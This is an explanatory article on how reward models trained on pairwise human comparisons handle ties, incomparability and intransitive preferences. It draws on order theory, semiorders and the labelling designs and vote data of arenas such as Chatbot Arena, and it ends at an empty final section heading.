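# Ties and non-transitive preferences in reward models trained on pairwise human comparisons

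## Reward models, pairwise labels and the language of preference orders

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as the answer's score. Developers of language models train it on human comparisons, in which an annotator marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The scores then guide the training of a second network, the policy, which is the language model that users talk to. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

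Annotators do not always prefer one answer to another. They may find both equally good, or good in ways they cannot compare. An annotator can also have no preference between A and B, or between B and C, and still prefer C to A. Equal scores cannot represent this pattern, because if A has the same score as B, and B has the same score as C, then A and C have the same score too. Anyone who trains or evaluates a reward model therefore has to decide how such judgments should affect the scores.

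### From two answers to a trained policy

The method predates ChatGPT, which made it widely known. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They fitted a reward function to the choices and trained an agent to maximize it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did the same with written answers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, producing OpenAI's InstructGPT models. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the basic template is still to collect preferences, fit a reward model and optimize a policy against it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how current recipes add other stages, such as reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

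In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert gives an example prompt that asks for the capital of France. Answer A is "Paris." Answer B is "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." His imaginary annotator prefers B. Both answers are correct, which is common in such data because the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one. A user who wanted only the name would pick A, and many people would have no preference.

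Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers for each of some 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. This figure doesn't show whether their disagreements were close calls, where a second look might have reversed the verdict, or real differences of taste. Some labelling forms offer a middle option such as "about the same". Others require the annotator to pick a winner, which is called a forced choice.

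To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model that already follows instructions and attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into a score, r. The difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt is the reward margin, d. Here d = r(B) − r(A). What connects the margin to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and to its later formalization by Bradley and Terry in 1952. It sets the chance that B beats A at

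P(B beats A) = exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = σ(d),

where σ is the logistic function. Let A have a score of 2 and B a score of 3. The margin is 1, exp(−1) is 0.37, and the win probability is 1/1.37, or 0.73. The model thus expects about 73 of 100 annotators to choose B. A margin of 2 raises the figure to 0.88 and a margin of 3 to 0.95.

Training works backwards from the choices to the scores. For each labelled pair the loss is

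loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks B and 1.31 if the annotator picks A. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all pairs, a procedure that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies as logistic regression on reward differences.

If many annotators judge the same pair and a fraction p of them choose B, the average loss is lowest when the margin d is log(p/(1 − p)). A 73% majority therefore pulls the margin towards 1, and an even split pulls it to 0. If only one annotator judges the pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and only contrary labels on similar pairs or some constraint built into the training will limit it. When the form makes an indifferent annotator choose and they pick B, the loss treats that label the same as a firm preference for B.

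In the last stage, the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. On its own, this would push the policy towards odd text that scores well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the policy's starting point, called the reference policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If π₀(y) is the probability of an answer y under the reference policy, then the policy that maximises expected reward minus the weighted penalty gives y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

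### Only margins count

Adding 100 to both scores in the example makes them 102 and 103, but the margin is still 1, the win probability is still 0.73, and the loss does not change. Comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to a constant. For language models, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this constant can differ for every prompt without changing any predicted preference. A score of 3 on the Paris question and a score of 5 on a request for a poem are therefore not evidence that the poem is the better response.

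The margin between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that one answer beats the other, but a single score has no definite meaning on its own. Developers can therefore set the zero point for convenience, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged 0. Doubling every score does change the predictions. A margin of 1 becomes 2, and the predicted chance that the higher-scoring answer wins rises from 73% to 88%. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly warns against treating a raw score as an absolute utility and recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to.

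The trained policy also depends on rewards only through margins. By the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(d/β), where d is the margin of B over A. Suppose the reference policy produces B twice for every three times it produces A. With a margin of 1 and β at 0.5, the factor is 7.4, and B becomes almost five times as likely as A. With a margin of 0, the factor is 1, and the odds stay as they were in the reference policy. Any gap between the two scores, whether or not it is justified, shifts the policy toward the higher-scoring answer.

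Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the best policy for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the margin, so the policy's probabilities can replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry loss, and the policy can learn directly from the labelled pairs. If training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, with β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or 0.14, and the win probability is 0.53. A policy trained this way contains an implicit reward model, and it treats pairs in which neither answer is better as the Bradley–Terry model does.

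### Words for orders

Order theory, the branch of mathematics that studies rankings of all kinds, has precise terms for the structure of annotators' judgments before anyone fits scores to them. We add a third answer, C, to the Paris question: "The capital of France is Paris." We also write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as good as Y". An annotator's view of the three answers can then be written as a list of the statements of this form that the annotator accepts.

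The relation ≽ is reflexive if every answer is at least as good as itself. It is transitive if X ≽ Z whenever X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z. For example, an annotator whose judgments are transitive and who accepts B ≽ C and C ≽ A also accepts B ≽ A. A relation that is reflexive and transitive is a preorder. A preorder is total if, for any two answers X and Y, at least one of X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X holds.

For two different answers there are four possibilities:

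| A ≽ B | B ≽ A | The annotator's view |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | A is strictly better (A ≻ B) |
| no | yes | B is strictly better (B ≻ A) |
| yes | yes | indifference: A and B are equally good (A ~ B) |
| no | no | incomparability: no ranking, not even as equals |

The first two rows make up the strict part of the preorder, where X ≻ Y means that X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. Indifference means that someone has compared the answers and judged them equally good, whereas incomparability means that there is no judgment of how they compare.

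One annotator likes B best for its extra facts and sees no difference between A and C. This annotator accepts B ≽ A, B ≽ C, A ≽ C and C ≽ A, along with the three reflexive statements. These statements form a total preorder whose strict part is B ≻ A and B ≻ C. Another annotator agrees that B improves on A but cannot say how the full sentence in C compares with either of them. Apart from the reflexive statements, this annotator accepts only B ≽ A. The result is a preorder but not a total one, because C is incomparable with both A and B. There are 29 possible preorders on three answers. Thirteen are total, and six of those are rankings without ties.

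A reward model can express only the thirteen weak orders of three responses. It ranks X at least level with Y whenever r(X) ≥ r(Y), and since any two scores can be compared, the resulting order is always total. Two responses can therefore be tied, if their scores are equal, but never incomparable. A network rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score, so in practice a tie has to mean that the scores are close, and someone has to decide how close.

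A tie label, which names no winner, may stand for indifference, incomparability, or uncertainty, where the annotator suspects that one answer is better but cannot tell which. A form with a single "tie" button does not separate indifference from incomparability. Christiano and colleagues let their annotators mark two clips as equally good or, separately, as impossible to compare, and treated the two labels differently in training.

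### What an equal score can hide

The Bradley–Terry model allows only two outcomes, A beats B or B beats A, so it assigns no probability to an annotator saying "neither". When the two answers have equal scores, it gives each outcome a probability of one half, which is a prediction of how forced choices will split.

If a hundred annotators all find A and B equally good, a forced-choice form makes them guess, and the votes split about fifty to fifty. The votes also split fifty to fifty in a second group, where fifty annotators firmly prefer A and fifty firmly prefer B. The best-fitting margin is about 0 in both cases, and the vote totals can't distinguish the groups because the form didn't record whether a vote was a guess or a firm preference. Yet the groups call for different policies, since either answer will satisfy everyone in the first group but disappoint half of the second.

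A third group produces equal scores in another way. Suppose 70 of the hundred prefer A to B, 70 prefer B to C and 70 prefer C to A, so that the majorities form a cycle. Each answer wins one comparison and loses another by the same margin, so the best-fitting scores are all equal. The model therefore predicts an even split in all three comparisons, although each was decided 70 to 30. The data contain these majorities, but as Fang and colleagues note, no set of scores can reproduce cyclic preferences.

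Equal scores can therefore mean that people are unanimously indifferent, that their opinions are divided, or that their preferences form a cycle. Conversely, answers that people consider equal can receive unequal scores. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which concerns reward models for generated video, reports that the plain Bradley–Terry loss often gives tied pairs sizeable margins and so fails to separate them from clear preferences. This is to be expected, because the loss keeps rewarding wider margins on every pair with a named winner.

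Developers have to decide whether a reward model should represent indifference explicitly, with labels that record ties and a likelihood that gives them a probability, or rank every pair. Forced choices are simple to collect and fit, and if two answers are equally good, it hardly matters which one the policy gives. Forced choices are harder to justify to the extent that ties conceal disagreement, or that the reward model learns score differences from annotators' guesses and the policy then optimizes for them.

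## Which preference relation stops being transitive, and when

The strict part of a preorder is always transitive, so strict preference stays transitive even when an annotator leaves some pairs unranked. Transitivity can fail in other relations that people build from the same judgments and mistake for strict preference or indifference. Each of these relations fails under an exact condition, and each failure corresponds to a mistake in a labelling form or in a few lines of code.

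### Strict preference survives the gaps

Suppose that X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z.

1. Since X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, transitivity of ≽ gives X ≽ Z.
2. If Z ≽ X held as well, then Z ≽ X and X ≽ Y would give Z ≽ Y, which Y ≻ Z rules out.
3. So X ≽ Z holds and Z ≽ X does not, which means X ≻ Z.

The proof does not require ≽ to rank every pair. Almost the same argument works for mixed chains, so if X ≻ Y and Y ~ Z, then X ≻ Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists these mixed rules and the absence of cycles among the consequences of a transitive ≽.

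Indifference is also transitive. If X ~ Y and Y ~ Z, then X ≽ Y ≽ Z gives X ≽ Z, and Z ≽ Y ≽ X gives Z ≽ X, so X ~ Z. An annotator whose judgments form a preorder therefore cannot find A equal to B, B equal to C, and C better than A. If the labels show that pattern, either some of the ties may stand for answers that the annotator could not compare, or the annotator's "at least as good as" relation may not be transitive.

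### Equal answers that beat each other

Two different answers can be equally good. If we say that X beats Y whenever X ≽ Y and X and Y are different texts, then two equally good answers each beat the other. The same definition works for "greater than" because two numbers that are each at least as great as the other are the same number.

The annotator who likes B best of the three Paris answers sees no difference between A and C. A is at least as good as C and is a different text, so A beats C, and C beats A for the same reason. Transitivity would then require A to beat itself, which the definition excludes. A single tie between different answers is enough to make the relation non-transitive. Without such ties, the definition gives the strict part of the preorder, as intended.

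In code, this mistake comes from using ≥ instead of >. Suppose annotators rate each answer from 1 to 7, and a script records a win for every ordered pair in which the first rating is greater than or equal to the second. Each pair with equal ratings then produces two wins, one in each direction. The Bradley–Terry loss on those two labels together is lowest when the two answers' scores are equal, so the labels do little harm to the scores. They do more harm in evaluation, because every reward model gets at least one of the two labels wrong and so cannot exceed 50% accuracy on such pairs.

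### When "not worse" turns into "better"

Under another rule, X beats Y unless Y is judged at least as good as X. This rule counts X as better simply because that judgment is missing, and it is transitive exactly when the preorder is total.

Suppose first that the preorder is total. If Y ≽ X fails, then X ≽ Y must hold, so X beats Y under the rule exactly when X ≻ Y. Strict preference is transitive, and here it is also a strict weak order. Two answers tie under the rule when X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X both hold, which is indifference, and indifference is also transitive.

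Now suppose the preorder is not total. Then there are two answers, X and Y, for which neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X holds. Under the rule, X beats Y because Y ≽ X fails, and Y beats X because X ≽ Y fails. If the rule were transitive, X would beat itself, which would mean that X ≽ X fails. But every preorder is reflexive, so the rule is not transitive.

The annotator who prefers B to A and cannot place C shows the failure in full:

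- A beats C, because the annotator does not accept C ≽ A.
- C beats B, because the annotator does not accept B ≽ C.
- A does not beat B, because the annotator does accept B ≽ A.

Under this rule, A beats C and C beats B, but A does not beat B. It also makes C beat A and B beat C. With B's win over A, the rule produces five of the six possible wins from an annotator who expressed one preference.

A developer can make this mistake by asking annotators "Is B at least as good as A?" and counting each "no" as a win for A, because an annotator who cannot compare the answers also has to reply "no".

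Recording "did not prefer B" as "preferred A" is a cruder version, and it causes errors even when the annotator can rank every pair. For example, a form might offer the options "first is better", "second is better" and "tie", while a script records the second answer as the winner if the annotator chose it and the first answer otherwise. Every tie then becomes a win for the answer shown first. If an annotator finds A, B and C equally good and sees the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A, the script records A over B, B over C and C over A, so an annotator with no preferences appears to have cyclic ones. If the form had always shown the answers in alphabetical order, the ties would have produced the ranking A, B, C, an error that is harder to notice because the ranking is transitive.

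### Ties that do not carry over

The remaining relation is the tie, which holds between two answers when neither is strictly better than the other. If we read a tie as indifference, we expect it to be transitive, and it is transitive exactly when strict preference is a strict weak order.

A strict weak order requires strict preference to be transitive and ties to carry over, meaning that if Z ties with both X and Y, then X ties with Y. When strict preference is transitive, the requirement on ties is equivalent to a condition that is easier to check on data: whenever X ≻ Y, every third answer Z loses to X or beats Y. To prove this, first suppose that ties carry over and X ≻ Y, but Z neither loses to X nor beats Y. Z cannot beat X, because it would then beat Y, and Y cannot beat Z, because X would then beat Z. So Z ties with both X and Y, which means that X ties with Y, contradicting X ≻ Y.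 Conversely, suppose that the condition holds and Z ties with both X and Y. Then Z neither loses to X nor beats Y, so X ≻ Y is impossible. Y ≻ X is impossible for the same reason, so X and Y tie.

The annotator who cannot compare C with A or B fails this test, because B beats A but C neither loses to B nor beats A. Totality is sufficient for passing the test but not necessary, since an annotator who cannot compare any of the three answers also passes. Every pair then ties, so the answers form a single tied group, even though the annotator never judged them to be equal.

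Counting the 29 possible preorders on three answers shows how often each relation fails:

| Relation between X and Y | Transitive exactly when | Preorders on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| X is strictly better | always | 0 |
| X is at least as good and not identical | no two different answers are equal | 10 |
| X is better unless Y is at least as good | the preorder is total | 16 |
| Neither is strictly better | strict preference is a strict weak order | 6 |

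Ties can also be non-transitive when the annotator is able to compare every pair. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes the classic example from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. A drinker prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, the first with one cube and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent within each of the 400 neighbouring pairs. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but the drinker prefers the first. Answers can form such a series too, for instance if someone pads a good answer with one needless word at a time.

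*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) builds a theory of preference around this limit of perception. Every item has a utility, and a person notices a difference in utility only if it is large enough. In the simplest version, which defines a semiorder, the threshold is the same everywhere. For example, three answers to a new prompt might have scores of 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for C, with an annotator who notices only differences greater than 1.

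- A and B differ by 0.6, so they tie.
- B and C differ by 0.6, so they tie.
- A and C differ by 1.2, so C beats A.

Strict preference is still transitive here, because two noticeable differences in a row add up to a larger one, which is also noticeable. Indifference is not transitive, and neither is "at least as good as" (≽). Suppose the annotator ties A with B and B with C, but prefers C to A. A tie counts as "at least as good" in both directions, so A ≽ B and B ≽ C hold, but A ≽ C does not. The judgments are therefore not a preorder, even though the annotator judges every pair. Real annotators have no such sharp cut-off, and probabilistic models replace it with a probability of a tie that falls as the margin grows.

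A developer who treats these ties as equality may wrongly infer missing comparisons. If A ties with B and B ties with C, the script adds a tie between A and C. Applied to the coffee, this puts all 401 cups into a single group. The developer may also require tied answers to have equal scores, which makes it impossible to score C above A. If a tie only means that two scores differ by at most 1, then scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 for A, B and C satisfy all three judgments.

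Non-transitive ties cause a less obvious problem in sorting. Suppose A ties with B, B ties with C, and C beats A. A program that swaps two neighbours only if the lower one beats the upper one will leave the list A, B, C (best first) unchanged, with A and C in the wrong order. It will also leave C, B, A unchanged, with A and C in the right order. Many standard sorting routines assume that the comparison is a strict weak order, and without one the result can depend on the order in which the answers arrived.

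### What numbers can represent

One score per answer is enough to represent a strict weak order. For a finite set, an answer's score can be the number of answers it beats. If X beats Y, then X also beats everything that Y beats, so X has the higher score. If X and Y tie, and X beats some Z, then Y must also beat Z, because the test above requires Y to lose to X or beat Z. The same holds with X and Y swapped, so they beat the same answers and have equal scores. Conversely, any assignment of scores yields a strict weak order. Suzuki credits Cantor with the general theorem, which covers every countable set and so applies to all the texts that a language model could produce.

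For semiorders the matching result comes from Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*. They simplified Luce's axioms to three conditions:

- No answer beats itself.
- If X beats Y and Z beats W, then X beats W or Z beats Y.
- If X beats Y and Y beats Z, then every answer W loses to X or beats Z.

Scores with a threshold of 1 must satisfy all three conditions. In the second, the margins of X over Y and of Z over W add up to more than 2. Pairing X with W and Z with Y leaves that sum unchanged, so at least one of the new margins exceeds 1. In the third, X is more than 2 above Z, so any W must be more than 1 below X or more than 1 above Z. The threshold loosens this requirement on W, which applies in a semiorder only after two wins in a row but in a strict weak order after a single win.

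Scott and Suppes proved the converse for finite sets. Whenever the three conditions hold, there are scores r for which X beats Y exactly when r(X) > r(Y) + 1. Luce had allowed the just noticeable difference to vary with the level of utility. A finite set doesn't need a varying threshold, because one can stretch or compress the scores until the threshold is the same everywhere.

Isaak's *Interval order representation via shortest paths* gives a short proof that can also be used to check labels. Each win requires the winner's score to exceed the loser's by more than 1, and each tie requires the two scores to be within 1 of each other. Each label therefore limits the difference between two scores, and these limits form a network whose nodes are the answers. Adding up the limits around a loop gives an upper bound on the difference between a score and itself. That difference is 0, so if the total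 is negative, no scores can satisfy the labels. If no loop has a negative total, the lengths of the shortest paths through the network are valid scores.

In the example with three answers, the two ties allow C to score up to 2 above A, and the win requires it to score more than 1 above A, so both conditions can hold. If the annotator had instead preferred C to B and B to A, and judged a fourth answer tied with both A and C, the wins would require a gap of more than 2 between A and C and the ties a gap of at most 2, so no scores could satisfy both.

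*Intransitive indifference with unequal indifference intervals* (Fishburn, 1970) allows each item its own range of indifference. Each answer then has an interval, and X beats Y when all of X's interval lies above all of Y's. The resulting preferences are called an interval order. Scott and Suppes's first two conditions guarantee such intervals for a finite set, and a semiorder is the special case in which all intervals have the same length. An answer of uncertain quality, such as a brilliant explanation with a doubtful final paragraph, could have a wide interval and tie with many answers that are clearly ranked among themselves.

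A last step, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is to let the threshold differ for every pair. Strict preference then no longer has to be transitive, but it still can't contain a cycle. Any finite set of strict preferences without a cycle can be represented this way.

Four answers form six pairs. If each pair can end in a win for either answer or in a tie, there are 3⁶, or 729, possible sets of labels. The table shows how many of them each kind of representation fits exactly.

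| Numbers used | X beats Y when | Sets of labels that fit |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | r(X) > r(Y) | 75 |
| One score and a fixed threshold | r(X) > r(Y) + 1 | 183 |
| An interval per answer | X's lower end is above Y's upper end | 207 |
| One score and a threshold for each pair | r(X) − r(Y) exceeds the pair's threshold | 543 |

The other 186 patterns contain a cycle. Annotators don't choose among the 729 at random, so these counts don't measure how often each case occurs in practice. By these counts, the fixed threshold gives the largest gain for the least complication, because it more than doubles the number of patterns that a single score can express and adds only one number to the whole model.

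A threshold also lets us rank tied answers by how they compare with other answers. Scott and Suppes's proof places X at or above Y if everything that beats X also beats Y, and everything that Y beats also loses to X. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and the annotator prefers C to A but sees no difference between A and B or between B and C. B ranks above A because C beats A but not B. C ranks above B because C beats A, while B beats nothing. This recovers the full order C, B, A.

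This inference depends on what the ties mean. The annotator who preferred B to A and could not place C produced the same pattern of labels, in which B beats A and C ties with both, so the same calculation would put C between B and A. That would be the right place for C if the annotator had merely failed to notice small differences, but it would be unfounded if the annotator had no basis for comparing C with the others. A developer cannot distinguish these cases from the three labels alone.

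### Filling in the missing rankings

Some developers would rather have a complete ranking than a record of which pairs are unranked. Szpilrajn (1930) proved in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* that every partial order, meaning a preorder in which no two different items are equal, can be extended to a total order without reversing any of its rankings.

For a finite set, the construction ranks one unranked pair at a time until every pair is ranked. For a pair X and Y, it puts X above Y, and to keep the relation transitive, it also puts everything at or above X above everything at or below Y. None of these additions can contradict an existing ranking, because that would require a chain of existing rankings from Y down to X, in which case the pair would already have been ranked.

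The construction would have worked equally well with Y above X, which is why the theorem is so little help in choosing a ranking. For the annotator who prefers B to A and cannot place C, there are three complete rankings: C, B, A; B, C, A; and B, A, C. Each agrees with everything the annotator said but adds two pairwise preferences that the annotator never expressed. With nine answers and no preferences, there are 362,880 complete rankings, and the annotator's judgments give no reason to choose one over another.

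Allowing ties in the resulting order adds more possible extensions. *Theory Szpilrajn*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, contains a computer-checked proof that any preorder extends to a total preorder in which equal answers can stay equal and strict preferences stay strict. In the example, C can now also tie with A or with B, which makes five possibilities.

The annotator's stated preferences are the ones that all the complete rankings share. Dushnik and Miller's *Partially Ordered Sets* (1941) uses this idea to represent a partial order by several total orders, with X above Y only if every total order puts X above Y. Two total orders are enough for the Paris answers. The rankings C, B, A and B, A, C agree that B is above A and disagree about everything else. A single score produces only one ranking and doesn't record the alternatives.

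Whether a complete ranking is a reasonable guess depends on why the annotator's preferences have a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that can be resolved in exactly one way, in several ways, or not at all. An annotator who cannot rank two computer programs may only need to run them, and a more careful annotation form could obtain the missing ranking. An annotator without a settled taste in poetry could come to prefer either of two poems. An annotator weighing a kind but vague reply against a blunt but accurate one may have no common standard for comparing them. A forced choice produces the same kind of label in all three cases, but only in the first is there a fact about the annotator's preference that the label can get right or wrong.

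Lahiri (2002), in *A simple proof of Suzumura's extension theorem for finite domains with applications*, shows that a set of strict preferences fits inside some ranking without ties exactly when it contains no cycle. So if the recorded wins contain no cycle, some set of scores reproduces all of them. A reward model that predicts every win correctly has found one of the rankings consistent with those wins, but its accuracy on them is no evidence for how it orders the pairs the annotator left open.

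Forcing a choice on each pair separately may not produce a ranking. Suppose the annotator who cannot place C prefers B to A, but has to compare C with each of them and flips a coin both times. The two flips have four equally likely outcomes. Three give complete rankings with B above A. In the fourth, A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A, so the labels form a cycle. One in four such annotators would appear to have cyclic preferences, even though their only real preference is for B over A. Asking for a full ranking of the three answers would prevent the cycle, but the position of C would still be a guess.

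## Collecting labels that say what a tie means

If the buttons offered to annotators don't record a distinction, nobody can recover it later. The choice of buttons therefore limits what a reward model can learn, whatever likelihood the developer uses.

### What the buttons record

A reward model trained on forced-choice labels can learn how often one answer beats another, but nothing about ties. These labels can also make indifference look like a preference. If ten annotators find two answers equally good and each picks at random, the vote will be 7–3 or more lopsided for 34% of such pairs. A 7–3 vote pulls the reward margin to 0.85.

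Asking annotators to rate answers as well as choose between them can recover some of the information that a forced choice hides. For the Indonesian dataset *IndoPref* (2025), annotators rated the relevance and fluency of each answer from 1 to 5 and also picked the best answer to each prompt. When two answers have the same ratings, a developer can flag the pair because the pick between them may be a guess. The pick may also be a real preference that a five-point scale is too coarse to show.

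A single tie button lets a model learn how likely a tie is at a given margin, but not why people declare one. Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, uses this design. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and either vote for a winner or declare a tie. The dataset paper, *compar:IA* (2026), reports more than 250,000 votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of how length and formatting affect these votes, dropped the ties and kept 137,293 votes with a winner. The public data still contain the ties, so other researchers can include them.

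Christiano and colleagues gave contractors two options for naming no winner. They recorded "equally good" as a label split evenly between the two clips, which pulls the margin to 0, and left out the pairs that contractors could not compare. They call those pairs incomparable, but the instructions told contractors to click "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. One example was a simulated pendulum that was off the side of the screen, which is a case of uncertainty that a wider camera angle would have resolved. The instructions also reserved "tie" for clips that look about the same, although two clips can look quite different and still be equally good.

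Rules for breaking ties also need care, because an annotator who follows one exactly can produce a cycle. For a simulated robot called Hopper, the contractors were to favour the clip in which it moved further to the right or, if the clips were roughly tied on distance, the one in which its centre was higher. Suppose "roughly tied" means within one metre, and the robot travels 1.2 metres in clip A, 0.6 in B and 0 in C, but is highest in C and lowest in A. Then B beats A on height, C beats B on height, and A beats C on distance. Without the tie-breaker, the same clips would give two ties and a win for A over C, which scores with a fixed threshold for ties can represent.

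The largest public source of votes is Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena. Its voters have been able to choose "both are bad" as well as "tie" since April 2023. The 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) released keep the two outcomes separate, but the site lets voters decide what each one means. LMArena's introduction for users says that everyone votes differently and that nobody has to vote if they are unsure, so voters who are unsure can leave no label. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, tells users to vote for the response they prefer and gives no guidance on ties.

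According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena introduced rankings in July 2026 that rely on reward models based on millions of these user preferences. Arena converts the difference between two answers' scores into a probability and uses it in place of a human vote. If the scores are equal, each answer gets half a vote, whether a person would have called both good or both bad.

Other arenas also separate "both good" from "both bad", but they use the labels differently. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a form with these two options and no neutral tie. Its ranking model scores every tie as 0.5, so which of the two a voter picks doesn't affect the ranking. In NVIDIA's *Arena*, a tool for comparing the outputs of two models, a "both bad" vote lowers both models' ratings. This can work when the models are also compared with others. But when a reward model scores two answers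 to one prompt, lowering both scores equally changes neither the margin nor the loss. To learn from "both bad" votes, a reward model needs either a second output for whether an answer is acceptable or a fixed score that counts as good enough.

### Draws between systems and ties between answers

Some evidence suggests that tie labels do more harm than good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 battles between text models, 24,000 between search assistants and 30,000 between models that can read images. In each set, 30% to 40% of the battles were draws.

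Rating systems borrowed from games treat a draw as evidence that the two players are equally strong. Under Elo, the system used in chess, a model rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.64. A draw counts as 0.5, so it lowers the higher-rated model's rating and raises the lower-rated one's.

Tang and colleagues went through the battles in chronological order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings before updating them. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, while still predicting draws. On average, accuracy rose in relative terms by 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online version of Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. For Bradley–Terry on the search battles, accuracy went from 46.3% to 47.3%, a relative gain of about 2%. Leaving out the same number of battles at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come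 merely from using fewer battles.

The same study also examined when draws occur, using GPT-4.1 to score the difficulty and subjectivity of the queries in 3,000 text battles from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for very easy queries and 1.35 times as likely for highly objective ones. The closeness of the two models' ratings had almost no effect. Across all 106,000 text battles, draws were less likely only in the most unequal tenth of pairings, and only slightly (risk ratio 0.89 to 0.96).

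Easy queries raise the draw rate moderately. If 35% of battles normally end in a draw, a ratio of 1.37 raises the figure to 48%, so more than half of battles on the easiest queries would still produce a winner. The difficulty ratings come from a language model and may not match what voters find easy.

The argument for ignoring draws is still good for leaderboards. Suppose half of all queries are so easy that two systems always draw, and the stronger system wins 70% of the rest. If each draw counts as half a win, the stronger system's average score is 0.60 and the margin between the systems is 0.41. If draws don't count, the average is 0.70 and the margin is 0.85, which correctly predicts how often the stronger system wins when there is no draw.

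A reward model, by contrast, scores particular answers rather than systems. If both systems answer "Paris." to the question about the capital of France, the draw gives little evidence about which system is better, but the two answers are equally good, so their margin should be 0. A reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn small margins for easy questions and larger ones for hard questions. If the developer drops the draws, the model gets no labels from the pairs that would train it to keep margins small on easy questions.

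Tang and colleagues show that the gap between two systems' ratings predicts draws poorly. That finding doesn't apply to reward models either, because a reward model with a tie outcome would use the gap between the two answers, which they did not measure. Two systems with equal ratings can give very different answers to the same query, and a strong and a weak system can give the same one.

### "Both are bad" answers a different question

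Tang and colleagues have one category for draws, so their results don't separate pairs of good answers from pairs of bad ones. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a log of about 1.8 million Chatbot Arena battles from May 2023 to August 2024 that records ties and rejections of both answers separately. Voters chose "tie" in 18.7% of battles and "both are bad" in 17.0%, so they rejected both answers in nearly half of the 35.7% of battles without a winner.

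To see whether voters' standards had changed, Chen and colleagues looked at the 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties barely changed (−0.09 points a month, standard error 0.22). The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, whose share fell by 1.62 points a month.

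The pattern also held within individual voters. Among voters who returned over at least a month, identified by network address, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also harsher in their first recorded vote. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the trend, because the share still rose by 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts. The log contains no prompt or answer text, so the study could not compare votes on identical answers. The log also ends in August 2024, so the current rate of change could be different.

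When voters did choose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that people can choose the better of two answers seen side by side without applying a standard, so a changing standard should have little effect on the choice. Rejecting both answers does depend on a standard, which they describe as a threshold the better answer has to reach. Suppose answer A has a quality of 0.4 and answer B has a quality of 0.6. A voter with a threshold of 0.5 votes for B. If the threshold rises to 0.7, the same voter clicks "both are bad", although B is still the better answer.

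When "both are bad" is in the same list as "A is better", a voter who rejects two poor answers can't also record which one they prefer, so the developer loses that comparison. The rising threshold also means that a rejection from 2023 and one from 2024 reflect different standards. Chen and colleagues suggest asking voters for a forced choice and, separately, asking whether each answer is acceptable. They also suggest keeping some fixed items in the stream to measure the drift. When they estimated the monthly changes from other models' pairs and subtracted them, the average trend for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

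A form can keep the tie option in the comparison and ask separately whether the answers are acceptable. This solves the problem with "both are bad" without forcing a choice. The tie share was stable while rejections rose, which suggests that people can judge whether two answers are equal without relying on a shifting standard of quality.

### Ten ties or a five–five split

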